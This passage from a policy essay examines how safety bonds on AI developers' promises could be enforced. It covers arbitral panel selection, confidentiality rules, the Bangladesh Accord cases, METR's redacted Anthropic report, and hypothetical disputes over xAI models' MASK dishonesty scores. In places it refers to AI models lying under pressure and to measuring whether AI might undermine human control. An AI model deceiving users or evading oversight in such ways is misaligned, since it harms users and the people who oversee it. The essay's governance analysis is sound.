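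The authority could instead keep a standing roster and choose from it by lot, as the Determinations Committees do with some of their outside reviewers. Nobody could then steer a case towards a particular person. But a simple lottery might assign three biosecurity specialists to a dispute about a model's honesty, so the authority would have to draw separately from groups with different skills. Whoever compiles the roster could also bias every case, so the beneficiaries and developers should both have a say in its membership before any dispute arises.

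Non-renewable terms would stop roster members from trying to please whoever decides on their reappointment. That temptation is already weak because there are so few cases and a lottery allocates them. Non-renewal would also keep removing people just as they had learned to decide cases, which is a serious drawback in a field with a few hundred specialists. A member near the end of her term might also be looking for her next job, perhaps with a developer. Long terms with no renewal would be reasonable, but non-renewal is probably the least useful of the safeguards.

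### Limits on working for developers

Employment rules deal more directly with the ties that matter in AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the companies they audit, and that people moving between auditors and developers in either direction wait out a cooling-off period. They recognise that strict rules could leave too few experts, and suggest that recent employees could still do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead. Similarly, in a bond dispute, an engineer who recently left xAI could explain the testing software to the panel but not vote.

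The employer's ties need limits too. By a common benchmark in other professions, a client threatens an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI evaluators could stay below those levels, because there are so few leading developers. Consulting is a particular danger. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit.

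A ban on future work for developers could drive away good candidates. Few researchers would rule out jobs at every leading developer for two years to join a roster when they might never be appointed to a case. A better rule would cover only members who sit on a case, and would bar them only from working for the developer involved, for perhaps a year after the decision.

Such a rule would not help a researcher whose next project needs xAI's cooperation. The bond could forbid xAI to withdraw access from panel members or their employers because of a decision. But xAI could give another reason for withdrawing it, so the bond should guarantee them at least the access they had before the case, for a fixed period. Panel members' fees should come from money set aside when the parties sign the bond, and should be the same whoever wins.

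### Drawing three names from twelve

Suppose the roster has 12 members, four of whom have ties to xAI. If the authority draws one name to decide the case, the chance of a conflicted decision-maker is 4 in 12, or 33%. If it draws three, there are 220 possible panels. Two members with ties can sit with one of the other eight in 48 ways, and three members with ties can sit together in four ways. The chance of a conflicted majority is therefore

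$$\frac{\binom{4}{2}\times 8+\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{12}{3}}=\frac{48+4}{220}\approx 24\%.$$

Three members are safer than one here, though perhaps by less than one might expect for three times the fees. About three-quarters of the possible panels would still include at least one person with ties to xAI, who could influence the others in private. And whether three are safer than one at all depends on how many roster members have ties:

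| Roster members with ties, out of 12 | Chance that a single member has ties | Chance that a majority of three have ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 33% | 24% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | 76% |
| 10 | 83% | 95% |

Once more than half the roster has ties, a larger panel makes a conflicted decision more likely.

Letting each side strike two names before the draw is worthwhile only if roster members must first disclose their ties. Suppose xAI strikes two of the eight members without ties. If the charity knows who has ties and strikes two of the four members who have them, the chance of a conflicted majority falls from 24% to 11%. If the charity doesn't know and strikes at random, the chance rises to 33%.

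Excluding the four members with ties and drawing from the other eight would be simpler and would reduce the risk to zero. The exclusion would apply only to cases against xAI, so the four could still hear claims against other developers. They might have a view about how strictly panels should treat the industry, but that is a weaker conflict than owning shares in the company whose case they are deciding.

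Exclusion works only with a fairly narrow definition of a tie. A definition that covered anyone who had ever relied on xAI for special access to a model might exclude ten of the twelve and leave too few for a panel. So it makes sense to exclude people with shares, recent jobs or current contracts, and to deal with access through the guarantee in the bond. The authority could also recruit statisticians and security engineers from outside the AI industry, and retired judges for disputes about wording. They would need more time to learn how the tests work, but most would have less to fear from a developer.

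### A beneficiary that comes back

If one well-funded body were the beneficiary of many bonds, the developer would lose most of its advantage in experience. That body would know which specialists had ties to which developers and which had misread a benchmark before. If the parties still had a say in appointments, an arbitrator who wanted more work would need to keep the trust of both sides, as labour arbitrators do with unions and employers.

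A body that is the beneficiary of many bonds would deal with the same developers year after year. It might drop a sound claim against xAI to keep the company's cooperation on their other bonds, or because xAI had threatened not to renew them. Developers would also prefer a lenient beneficiary if they could choose. The body's funding should therefore not depend on how many bonds it holds, and the bond could let a second organisation bring a claim if the main beneficiary declines to.

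A small charity could get some of the same benefit by hiring lawyers who often appear before these panels. But if bond disputes remain rare, no firm will have much experience with them, and most lawyers who understand AI may already work for developers. The charity's lawyers would then need the same conflict check as the panel.

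## Can a private decision on AI safety be accountable to the public?

An appointing authority can draw a panel with no ties to xAI, but if the case stays secret, people who use Grok cannot know this and may never learn that there was a case. The charity would be claiming the $20 million on their behalf, so they have more reason than most outsiders to want to know what happened.

How much the public learns depends on several separate choices, which people tend to treat as one when they call arbitration private. A tribunal can close its hearings and still publish its award with full reasons. It can let the public watch the lawyers argue about what xAI promised, but seal the test logs. Or it can close the whole proceeding but let the charity announce afterwards that it won.

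### What the usual rules keep secret

Parties who adopt a set of arbitration rules also adopt its default position on secrecy, and the defaults differ more than arbitration's reputation suggests.

| Rules | Who may attend the hearing | What the parties must keep secret | Publication of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules | Only those involved, unless the parties agree otherwise | No general duty | Needs every party's consent or a legal reason, such as a court case |
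| LCIA rules (2020) | Only those involved, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing | The award, materials created for the case, and the other side's non-public documents | LCIA needs the consent of the parties and the tribunal |
| JAMS general rules | The parties and, if the arbitrator allows, others with a direct interest | No general duty, though the arbitrator can protect sensitive information | JAMS and the arbitrator must keep the award confidential |

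UNCITRAL acknowledges that neither its Arbitration Rules nor its Model Law regulates the confidentiality of proceedings. The Rules close the hearing and restrict publication of the award, but they would not stop the charity from telling a journalist that it had filed a claim. Under the JAMS rules, the charity could probably announce that it had won, as long as it revealed nothing covered by the protective order.

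The law of the seat may impose a duty of confidentiality even if the arbitration rules do not. English courts generally treat an arbitration as confidential even if the contract does not mention confidentiality, whereas Australia's highest court has declined to do so. Expert determination usually has no institutional rules, so the parties have to address confidentiality in the contract.

Parties who want more secrecy can add UNCITRAL's (2024) Model Clause on Confidentiality. Each side must then keep every aspect of the case confidential, including its existence, non-public information from the other side, and any non-public decision or award. A side may still disclose information when the law requires it, to protect or pursue a legal right or interest, to enforce or challenge the award in court, or to get advice from lawyers, accountants or other professionals.

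There is no exception for the public interest. Suppose the charity learned from xAI's documents that a model already on sale could help someone build a weapon. It could warn a regulator if a law required it to. Otherwise it would have to argue that public safety was one of its own legal interests, which would be risky for a small charity because xAI could sue if the charity was wrong.

The clause also requires experts and witnesses to sign confidentiality undertakings. A researcher who reran MASK for the tribunal and found a fault in the scoring might be unable to tell the test's maintainers. UNCITRAL offers optional wording that keeps the duty of confidentiality in force even if an award is made public unlawfully. Under that wording, the charity might be unable to discuss a decision that was already public.

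The last paragraph of the clause is more useful for a bond because it lets the tribunal make confidentiality orders when a party asks. In the examples in UNCITRAL's notes, an order may restrict a document to the lawyers or to the experts, or let a party submit it with parts blacked out. The party seeking protection must justify it, and the tribunal hears both sides before deciding. A bond could adopt this paragraph without the blanket duty in the first one.

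### Why a developer would want secrecy

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not share all its safety information with the public because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

The danger of misuse is the better reason for keeping evidence private. If the charity claimed that xAI had failed to protect a model against theft, the evidence would show a thief which weak points to try. A dispute about whether a model could help with a cyberattack might depend on the exact prompts that got it to help. Safety test questions may also need to stay secret, because a developer that has seen them can train its next model to pass.

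Commercial sensitivity also deserves some weight, but it is little reason to prefer arbitration to a court, since judges seal trade secrets too. Developers are also tempted to call a document commercially sensitive when it is only embarrassing, and an outsider cannot tell the difference without reading it.

A public accusation can harm a developer even if the tribunal later rejects it. A charity could file a weak claim for the headlines and settle for a small sum. Companies often face public lawsuits and seem to survive the unfounded ones, but the harm is still a reason to publish the developer's answer together with the claim, and perhaps to delay both until the answer is ready.

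Nearly all these reasons for secrecy concern particular documents, and they rarely justify hiding the existence of a case, the names of the parties or the result. The main exception is a finding that would reveal an unfixed flaw.

### What the public loses

Most commercial arbitrations concern the parties' own money, and if both prefer privacy, outsiders have little ground for complaint. A safety bond is different because it protects people who take no part in the hearing. If the hearing is private, they cannot check whether the charity argued the case properly or gave it up too easily. A regulator considering another promise from the developer would not know how well it had kept this one.

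Secrecy also prevents a decision from guiding later cases between other parties. If a tribunal ruled in private that a modified version of MASK still counted, xAI could use the ruling in its next case, but other developers and charities with bonds on the same test would not know about it. Publishing the ruling would remove xAI's advantage with almost no drawback.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the AI safety field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Forfeiture decisions could supply some of the missing standards, since each would apply a written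 promise to a real model, but only if other people can read the decisions.

Publicity can also deter. Suppose that breaking its promise lets a developer release a model early and gain $25 million, and that it has a 90% chance of forfeiting its $20 million bond as a result. If the forfeiture stays secret, the expected loss is

$$0.9 \times \$20\ \text{million} = \$18\ \text{million},$$

so the breach pays. If a public finding would also cost it $15 million in lost business, the expected loss rises to

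$$0.9 \times (\$20\ \text{million} + \$15\ \text{million}) = \$31.5\ \text{million},$$

and the breach no longer pays.

The $15 million is the doubtful part. xAI itself published the failing score for Grok Code Fast 1, which suggests that it did not expect the publicity to do it much harm. A finding by a neutral panel might do more damage than a score in a model card followed by criticism on a blog, particularly with large business customers. Nobody has measured this effect for AI safety promises.

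Finally, keeping decisions private makes errors harder to catch. A court will seldom correct a tribunal that misreads a benchmark, so other researchers are the only people likely to notice. They can point out the mistake if they can read the tribunal's reasons. That would not return the forfeited money, but it could keep the next panel from making the same mistake.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The closest precedent for an arbitrated safety promise comes from the clothing industry. On 24 April 2013, a multi-storey building in Dhaka collapsed and killed over a thousand garment workers who made clothes for well-known Western brands. *The Bangladesh Accord* (Dunning, 2018) describes the contract that followed, in which clothing companies and international trade unions agreed to a programme of factory inspections and repairs. Over 200 companies from more than 20 countries joined. Dunning was one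 of the three arbitrators who later heard cases under the contract.

The workers did not sign, but two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, could enforce the promises, much as the charity would for Grok's users. However, unions answer to their members, some of whom work in the industry concerned, while a safety charity might answer only to its trustees and donors.

Clause 5 of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) sent every dispute first to a steering committee. Unions and companies held equal numbers of seats, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee had at most 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either party could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process". Courts in a signatory's home country could enforce the award against it, under the New York Convention where it applied.

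In *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, Levine and Ambast write that the main obstacles in the two cases included the clause's failure to address several key issues, the question of how open the proceedings should be, and the need for an efficient way to handle claims about many factories at once. Levine was the tribunal's secretary, so the study draws on inside knowledge but may be sympathetic to the tribunal.

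Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* had warned that because arbitration was available only as an appeal, the arbitrators might only be able to correct the committee's errors. The New York Convention also seemed to cover an award but not the committee's decision, so a union that had won before the committee might have to go through an appeal to get an award that foreign courts would enforce. An AI bond would have the same weakness if a technical panel decided first and arbitration followed only on appeal. The commentary nevertheless suggested that the parties would probably find a way to make the clause work, and they mostly did.

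IndustriALL and UNI started two cases in 2016, each against a different brand. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers repair dangerous factories in time and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an intergovernmental body that administers arbitrations, handled both cases under UNCITRAL's Arbitration Rules, which contain no general provision on confidentiality.

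The tribunal had to address confidentiality before it could consider the claims about the factories. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 1*, the brands wanted at least two weeks to consult lawyers in Bangladesh and the Netherlands about which law applied, and warned that the preliminary issues might significantly affect the rest of the case. A sentence on confidentiality in the Accord could have avoided some of this work.

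In September 2017, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the tribunal ruled on the brands' objection that the claims were inadmissible and gave directions on confidentiality and transparency. The claims went ahead. According to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*, the decision confirmed that both the companies' commitments and the dispute process were binding. A month later, the tribunal issued a protocol on confidentiality and transparency in *Procedural Order No. 4* (2017).

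The published documents show roughly which details the tribunal made public and which it kept confidential. They identify who brought the cases and who the arbitrators were, and they include the tribunal's orders, but they omit the brands' names. When the institution announced the preliminary decision in *Arbitrations under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2017), it identified them only as two global fashion brands.

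This compromise gave the public a precedent on procedure and spared the brands most of the embarrassment. There were more than 200 signatories, so a shopper who knew that two of them had faced claims could not guess which. The same compromise would fail for AI, because readers would recognise a decision about the MASK score of Grok Code Fast 1 even with xAI's name blacked out. Anonymity might work for a dispute about a model the developer never released, but in most cases a published decision on an AI bond would have to either identify the developer or reveal very little.

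IndustriALL and UNI announced a settlement with the first brand in December 2017, three months before the planned hearings. They said it would ensure repairs to the brand's supplier factories and make substantial funds available for them (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Settlement agreement reached with one fashion brand in arbitration case*, 2017). The second brand also settled, and the tribunal terminated both cases in July 2018. By then, the brands had met all the terms, including paying more than $2.3 million towards the repair of unsafe factories (The Independent (Bangladesh), *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed*, 2018). The Accord was to distribute the money among all eligible factories rather than give it to the claimants.

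The two cases are good evidence that a body acting for other people can take large companies to binding arbitration over safety promises and obtain money. They also show that a tribunal can open part of a case to the public when the contract has no rule on this. But both brands settled before any arbitrator decided whether they had broken their promises, so outsiders can't tell how the tribunal would have read the Accord or whether a court would have enforced its award. The brands may have settled because they expected to lose, or because $2.3 million cost less than a hearing. It's also unclear whether keeping their names secret helped, since a brand that expected publicity might have settled sooner or fought harder to clear its name.

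In 2021 unions and brands replaced the agreement with the International Accord. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* explains that the steering committee was to adopt a new dispute process, with timelines, designed to be fair and efficient, and to follow the 2013 procedures in the meantime. This lets the committee fill gaps without asking every company to sign again. A similar arrangement would be riskier for an AI bond, because developers on the committee might learn that a claim was coming and propose new secrecy rules before the charity filed it.

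### What METR could not publish

No AI company has been through anything like the Accord cases, but Anthropic and METR have tried an arrangement in which an outsider sees secret evidence and publishes a conclusion. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

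Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

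METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

These rights make a considerable difference to readers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the public figures are only the part of the argument METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. Without the disclosure, he might have taken the public figures for the whole case. But he still has to trust METR about the rest. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

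Anthropic's redactions soon caused a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that Anthropic could have a reason not to publish commercial secrets and still show them to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

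Byrne's distinction is sound, and a bond agreement could build it in from the start by naming a public body that will receive the full decision, even if the public version omits parts of it. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend a summary or redacted report for outsiders and the complete report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. If the parties wait until after a damaging decision to discuss who may see it, the developer will have a strong reason to refuse disclosure.

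METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A forfeiture panel would face a similar question, whether a company has crossed a line that it drew itself. But the panel would have to decide whether the line had been crossed, not just whether it plausibly had, so that a bank would know whether to release $20 million.

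METR's experience applies only partly to bond disputes. Anthropic invited the assessment and had no bond at stake, so a developer defending one would probably want to redact more. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to look open and to protect its secrets. METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates have given it access and computing credits. A panel with a guaranteed fee and a contractual right to publish would be in a stronger position than METR. In a bond dispute, the opposing charity's lawyers could also object to a redaction, and the tribunal could overrule the developer.

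### Should arbitration be available at all?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would let victims of catastrophic AI harm sue in any competent court, even if a contract required arbitration. Developers of the most powerful models would be liable without proof of fault. The harm would have to reach a high threshold, such as 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or over $1 billion in property damage within a year.

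The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence about design and safety choices stays inside the developers' laboratories. This is a reason to drop the requirement to prove fault, as the bill does. Arbitration's usual restrictions on document requests would make the evidence even harder to reach.

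The override would not stop an arbitration about a safety bond, because it applies only to claims under the act, and a developer can break a promise about MASK without causing a catastrophe. If a disaster did follow, the victims could sue while the charity pursued the bond in arbitration. A developer could challenge the override if the victims had accepted terms with an arbitration clause, because the US Supreme Court has repeatedly held that federal arbitration law takes precedence over state rules that single out arbitration agreements for unfavourable treatment. Victims who had never agreed to arbitrate would not need the override to sue.

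A negotiated bond can still raise these concerns. The charity can bargain over the bond, while customers have little real choice about an arbitration clause in a company's terms of service. But the people the charity represents, like those customers, did not bargain. They lose nothing if the arbitration leaves their own right to sue intact, and the bond should state that it does, though they still lack information.

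### Sealing the evidence and publishing the finding

The bond's terms could keep the technical evidence confidential but require the tribunal to publish its finding, its reasons and the vote. How well this works depends on what the parties dispute.

In a case about xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, the tribunal could publish everything except perhaps some correspondence, because the score, the promise and the exception for particular types of release are already public. It could also hear the legal argument in public, as a court would.

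Grok 4 Fast would need more care. The panel might have rerun MASK with unpublished questions, which ought to stay unpublished. But it could still release the score, the settings, the number of questions and the error rate of the automated scoring, and outsiders could do a good deal with those. Suppose the rerun used 1,000 questions and gave a dishonesty rate of 47%. If the questions are a fair sample of the situations the test is meant to cover, the usual 95% margin of error is

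$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{1000}} \approx 3.1\%.$$

The true rate could be from about 44% to just over 50%. Even without seeing the questions, a statistician could point out that the result was close to the limit and ask how the panel had dealt with that.

A claim about "adequate" protection against theft is the hardest. Most of the evidence would describe weaknesses, and a convincing set of reasons would be a guide for thieves. The public version might be as short as this:

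> The panel finds, by two votes to one, that the developer broke its promise to protect the model against theft. The finding depends mainly on sealed evidence about who could copy the model. The dissenting member accepted that evidence but considered the protection adequate by other developers' standards.

A redacted decision is still worth publishing because it tells the public who won and that the disagreement was about the standard and not the facts. But nobody outside could check whether the tribunal was right, so the bond should require the complete decision to be sent to a regulator or another public body with staff qualified to read it. If the weakness still exists, the tribunal could delay publication until the developer has fixed it, with a limit of perhaps 90 days so that slow repairs do not delay publication indefinitely.

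The developer should not have the control over redactions that Anthropic had over those in METR's report. It could propose them, the charity's lawyers could respond, and the tribunal could decide, on the model of UNCITRAL's last paragraph. The bond could also copy METR's safeguards by requiring the tribunal to describe the kind of material removed in each cut and to state whether the result depended on it. The tribunal has to finish this before it signs its final award, because its powers generally end then. The parties would probably have to add a week or two to a 45-day timetable.

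It seems better for a panel to publish its members' names, the vote count and any dissent without saying who voted which way, at least while the field is so small. The committees that rule on credit default swaps have published votes by name. Doing the same here would let outsiders see whether a specialist with ties to developers always sided with them, but with a handful of cases a year, that pattern would take a long time to emerge. A researcher who depends on xAI for access to its models, however, would have reason to worry from her first vote. Leaving out who cast each vote protects her only a little on a panel of three, because readers may guess who dissented anyway.

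None of these rules helps if the parties settle, as both brands did under the Accord. xAI could offer the charity $5 million to withdraw its claim on condition that it never mentioned the matter again. The charity might have good reasons to accept, such as doubts about its evidence or too little money for lawyers. The bond should therefore require the parties to publish the fact that a claim was made, the sum paid and a short explanation from the charity of why it accepted.

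Requiring disclosure would make some settlements harder to reach. A developer pays partly for confidentiality, and without it may offer less or insist on a full hearing. But a settlement over a safety promise takes something from people who had no part in negotiating it, and they should at least be told about it. The requirement should bind both the charity and the developer, and they should not be able to waive it, since both may prefer to keep the amount secret when they settle.

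## How would the same dispute run in each forum?

Suppose the charity's $20 million bond on xAI's promise about MASK had come in three versions that differed only in who decides disputes. The first sends disputes to an arbitral tribunal, and the second sends them to one machine-learning researcher acting as an expert. The third sends them to a panel of two researchers and a lawyer, whose decision binds at once, though either side can reopen it in arbitration. The charity files its claim on 1 September 2025, six days after xAI published the 71.9% score for Grok Code Fast 1.

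### The coding model

xAI accepts its own score, so in all three versions the argument is about whether the promise covered a coding model. The charity would point out that xAI ran nearly the same tests on this model as on Grok 4, because customers could use it for general chat. It left out the tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but kept MASK. If honesty did not matter in a coding model, xAI could have left out MASK too. xAI would reply that a company can run a test without agreeing that a limit applies. Knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone choose between these arguments.

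An ICC arbitration moving at the median speed would produce an award in August 2027, while a sole arbitrator under UNCITRAL's fast clause would normally issue one by mid-December 2025.

The researcher would have nothing to measure, and xAI would probably ask a court to rule that she had no authority to decide what the promise meant. A Delaware judge would be more likely to agree than an English one.

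The panel could give a provisional decision by mid-October, with the lawyer leading on what the promise meant. xAI would then have to start an arbitration to get the money back, and the arbitration might last until late 2027. If xAI did not start one within 60 days, the decision would become final before the end of the year.

| | Arbitration | Single expert | Panel, then arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
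| Who decides the score | The tribunal, with technical help if the parties dispute it | The expert | The panel, then the tribunal if either side objects |
| Who decides whether the promise covered a coding model | The tribunal | The expert if the bond clearly says so, otherwise a court | The panel, then the tribunal if either side objects |
| Days to a decision | About 700 at the ICC median, or 45 to 90 from the appointment on UNCITRAL's fast track | 30 under a typical clause, plus perhaps 365 to 730 if xAI goes to court | 30 to 60 from the appointment, plus the length of an arbitration if xAI objects |
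| What the public learns if the bond doesn't require publication | Perhaps that the charity won, but not the reasons | Probably nothing, unless someone sues | Perhaps an early result that a tribunal may later reverse |
| How xAI could resist | Attack the procedure in the courts at the seat | Argue that the expert exceeded her authority, or refuse to pay and make the charity sue | Start a fresh arbitration |

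Fast arbitration suits this dispute best because its decision is quick and hard to reopen. Expert determination is probably the slowest forum if xAI resists, although it looks like the fastest. A lawsuit would at least make the dispute public, which might discourage xAI from suing.

Expert determination would suit a claim over Grok 4 Fast better than arbitration, provided the bond specified the settings. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of MASK's questions and kept 500 private to detect models that had learned the public ones. A researcher appointed as the expert would know when to ask for the private set, and the bond should let her use it. She would also know that 500 questions give a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 47% from 50%.

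If the bond didn't specify the settings, the dispute would again be about what the bond means, which is a question for a tribunal. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, lists the reasoning version under its own name, with the 47% rate. The charity could argue from this that the non-reasoning version is a separate product, with a failing score of 63%.

### A late report

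xAI (2025) published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025 and wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months. The update came out in August, three months late. Suppose a developer had put $20 million behind a similar promise, to publish a risk report by 20 May, and had published nothing by then.

Anyone can check the date, so the parties don't need an expert. They may not need an arbitrator either, because they could instruct the bank to pay the charity unless the developer delivers a copy of the report by the deadline. The bank can check that without judging anyone's conduct.

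The developer could get round that instruction by delivering a thin document with the right title. Gallagher writes that xAI's February draft consisted largely of placeholders. The charity would therefore need the right to argue before an arbitrator that a document was not really a risk report. If the bond had copied xAI's wording, the developer could also argue that it had only stated a plan and had promised nothing. A single arbitrator could decide either point on documents alone within 45 days. A panel followed by arbitration would mean two proceedings over a question that one lawyer could answer.

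### Safeguards alleged to be inadequate

In its August 2025 framework, xAI described its security as sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Suppose a bond turned this into a promise, and the charity claimed that xAI's security fell short, although nothing had been stolen. The decision-maker would have to judge whether a hypothetical thief would succeed.

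A tribunal of lawyers might take two years and still have difficulty choosing between the two sides' security experts. A single security specialist would understand the evidence much better, but her opinion alone would settle the matter, with little chance of correction. She might also need more than 30 days to inspect the developer's systems.

A panel followed by arbitration is the best option here, because three specialists can correct one another's odd opinions and a tribunal can correct the panel. However, if the tribunal decides the whole dispute again, lawyers may replace the specialists' judgment with their own. The bond could require the tribunal to accept the panel's technical findings unless they were clearly wrong, or to include a security specialist. In any of the three forums, the public would learn little beyond the result.

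A promise can be worded so that checking it depends more on measurement and less on judgment. xAI's June 2026 framework, for example, bases its security on NIST 800-171, a list of security requirements from an American standards agency. An auditor can check the list item by item, so a single expert could probably handle a claim based on it. Such a promise would be easier to judge but might protect people less, because a developer could satisfy every item and still lose its model to a kind of theft the list doesn't cover.

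xAI went the other way with honesty when it replaced the MASK limit with an overall judgment of the evidence. A researcher could have settled many disputes about the limit by running a test. A dispute about the new criterion would need a panel or tribunal, and the charity would find a breach much harder to prove.

### Do independent readers agree on what a developer promised?

If competent people read the same promise differently, the result depends on who decides. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on how often such readers might disagree. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Readers decided whether each commitment had changed materially, whether the change strengthened or weakened it, and whether the developer had announced the change.

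Zhu measured agreement between readers with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two readers classified a sample of fifty commitments without seeing Zhu's answers. Their agreement with those answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 for both readers on what kind of change it was. Agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, partly announced it or kept silent, below the 0.667 minimum Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreements on this last question were between "announced" and "partly announced".

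These figures probably overstate how well human arbitrators would agree. Both readers were AI models from Anthropic, as was the model that helped with the original classification, so they may interpret text in similar ways. Zhu was the only person who classified the commitments. The readers also followed a detailed rulebook, and they were comparing two texts, which is easier than deciding whether a company did what a text required.

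The rulebook is still a good idea for a bond. Under Zhu's rules, a list that begins with "including" binds the developer to every item, while one that begins with "for example" only illustrates. A present-tense statement of practice counts as the strongest kind of commitment. The MASK limit was such a statement, so under these rules xAI could not easily argue that it had only described a practice. A tribunal is not bound by a researcher's rulebook, but the parties could attach one to the bond and agree to follow it.

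They should also attach the promise itself, not a link to it. Zhu found nine cases in which developers had replaced a document at the same address or under the same version label.

The difficulty of classifying partial announcements is a reason to be wary of graded penalties. When Zhu re-examined the disputed answers, the share of material changes that developers had not announced at all fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because many were reclassified as "partly announced". The share that developers had not fully announced barely changed, from 67% to 64%. A bond that took $20 million for a serious breach and $5 million for a minor one would have a similar boundary between the two, and $15 million would depend on which side a breach fell.

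### Dividing the dispute between experts and a tribunal

If experts are better at measuring and lawyers at interpreting, the obvious solution is to divide the questions accordingly. The bond would list the measurements an expert can make and attach the method for each. Either side could ask the expert to make one of these measurements, and the tribunal would have to accept the result unless it contained a manifest error. The tribunal would decide what the promise meant, whether the result amounted to a breach and how much of the bond the developer forfeited.

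In a claim over Grok 4 Fast, the researcher would take perhaps 30 days to report the model's dishonesty rate with and without reasoning. The tribunal, rather than the researcher, would then interpret the contract to decide which rate counted, and it would not have to choose between two hired experts.

The main flaw is that the parties will fight over how to classify each question. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court settled such a fight between the engineering company Chicago Bridge & Iron and Westinghouse, which had bought Chicago Bridge's nuclear power plant business. *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Westinghouse Electric Company LLC*, by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, the firm that represented Chicago Bridge, puts the disputed price adjustment at $2 billion. The contract sent disputes about the final price to an independent auditor. According to the court's opinion, he was to act as an expert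 and give a brief written decision within 30 days.

A question can fall within an expert's field but outside the expert's authority. Westinghouse wanted the expert to consider whether Chicago Bridge's past accounts had followed proper accounting principles, which sounds like a question for an auditor. The lower court agreed, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed, holding that the expert's task was "confined to a discrete set of narrow disputes" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancellor's Chicago Bridge Ruling*, 2017). Two courts therefore had to rule on what a 30-day procedure could cover.

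Broad wording may not prevent this. Maitland Chambers' *Persimmon Homes Ltd v Woodford Land Ltd* describes an English case in which the judge declined to read the contract's phrase "any dispute arising between the parties" literally. One side wanted the court to correct the written contract, arguing that it misstated what they had agreed. The judge saw no presumption that an expert should decide, and held that only a court could make the correction.

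The parties would have plenty to dispute in AI test results. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, a trading name of xAI, reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. Grok 4 scored 43% on the original MASK. The newer model may well be more honest, but the scoring rule could also account for much of the difference, since MASK often puts a model under pressure by giving it a role.

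xAI would call the new rule a technical correction, which the expert should assess. The charity would say that it changes what counts as a lie, and therefore what xAI promised. It could add that Ren and colleagues had already tried to leave clear role-playing out of the test, so the remaining roles were meant to count. Both descriptions are reasonable.

Sometimes there is no score to dispute. xAI reported no MASK score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode because the test overrides instructions that the agents need. An expert can say whether the test could be made to work, but she has no special insight into whether a developer that promised to pass a test may release a product on which the test cannot be run.

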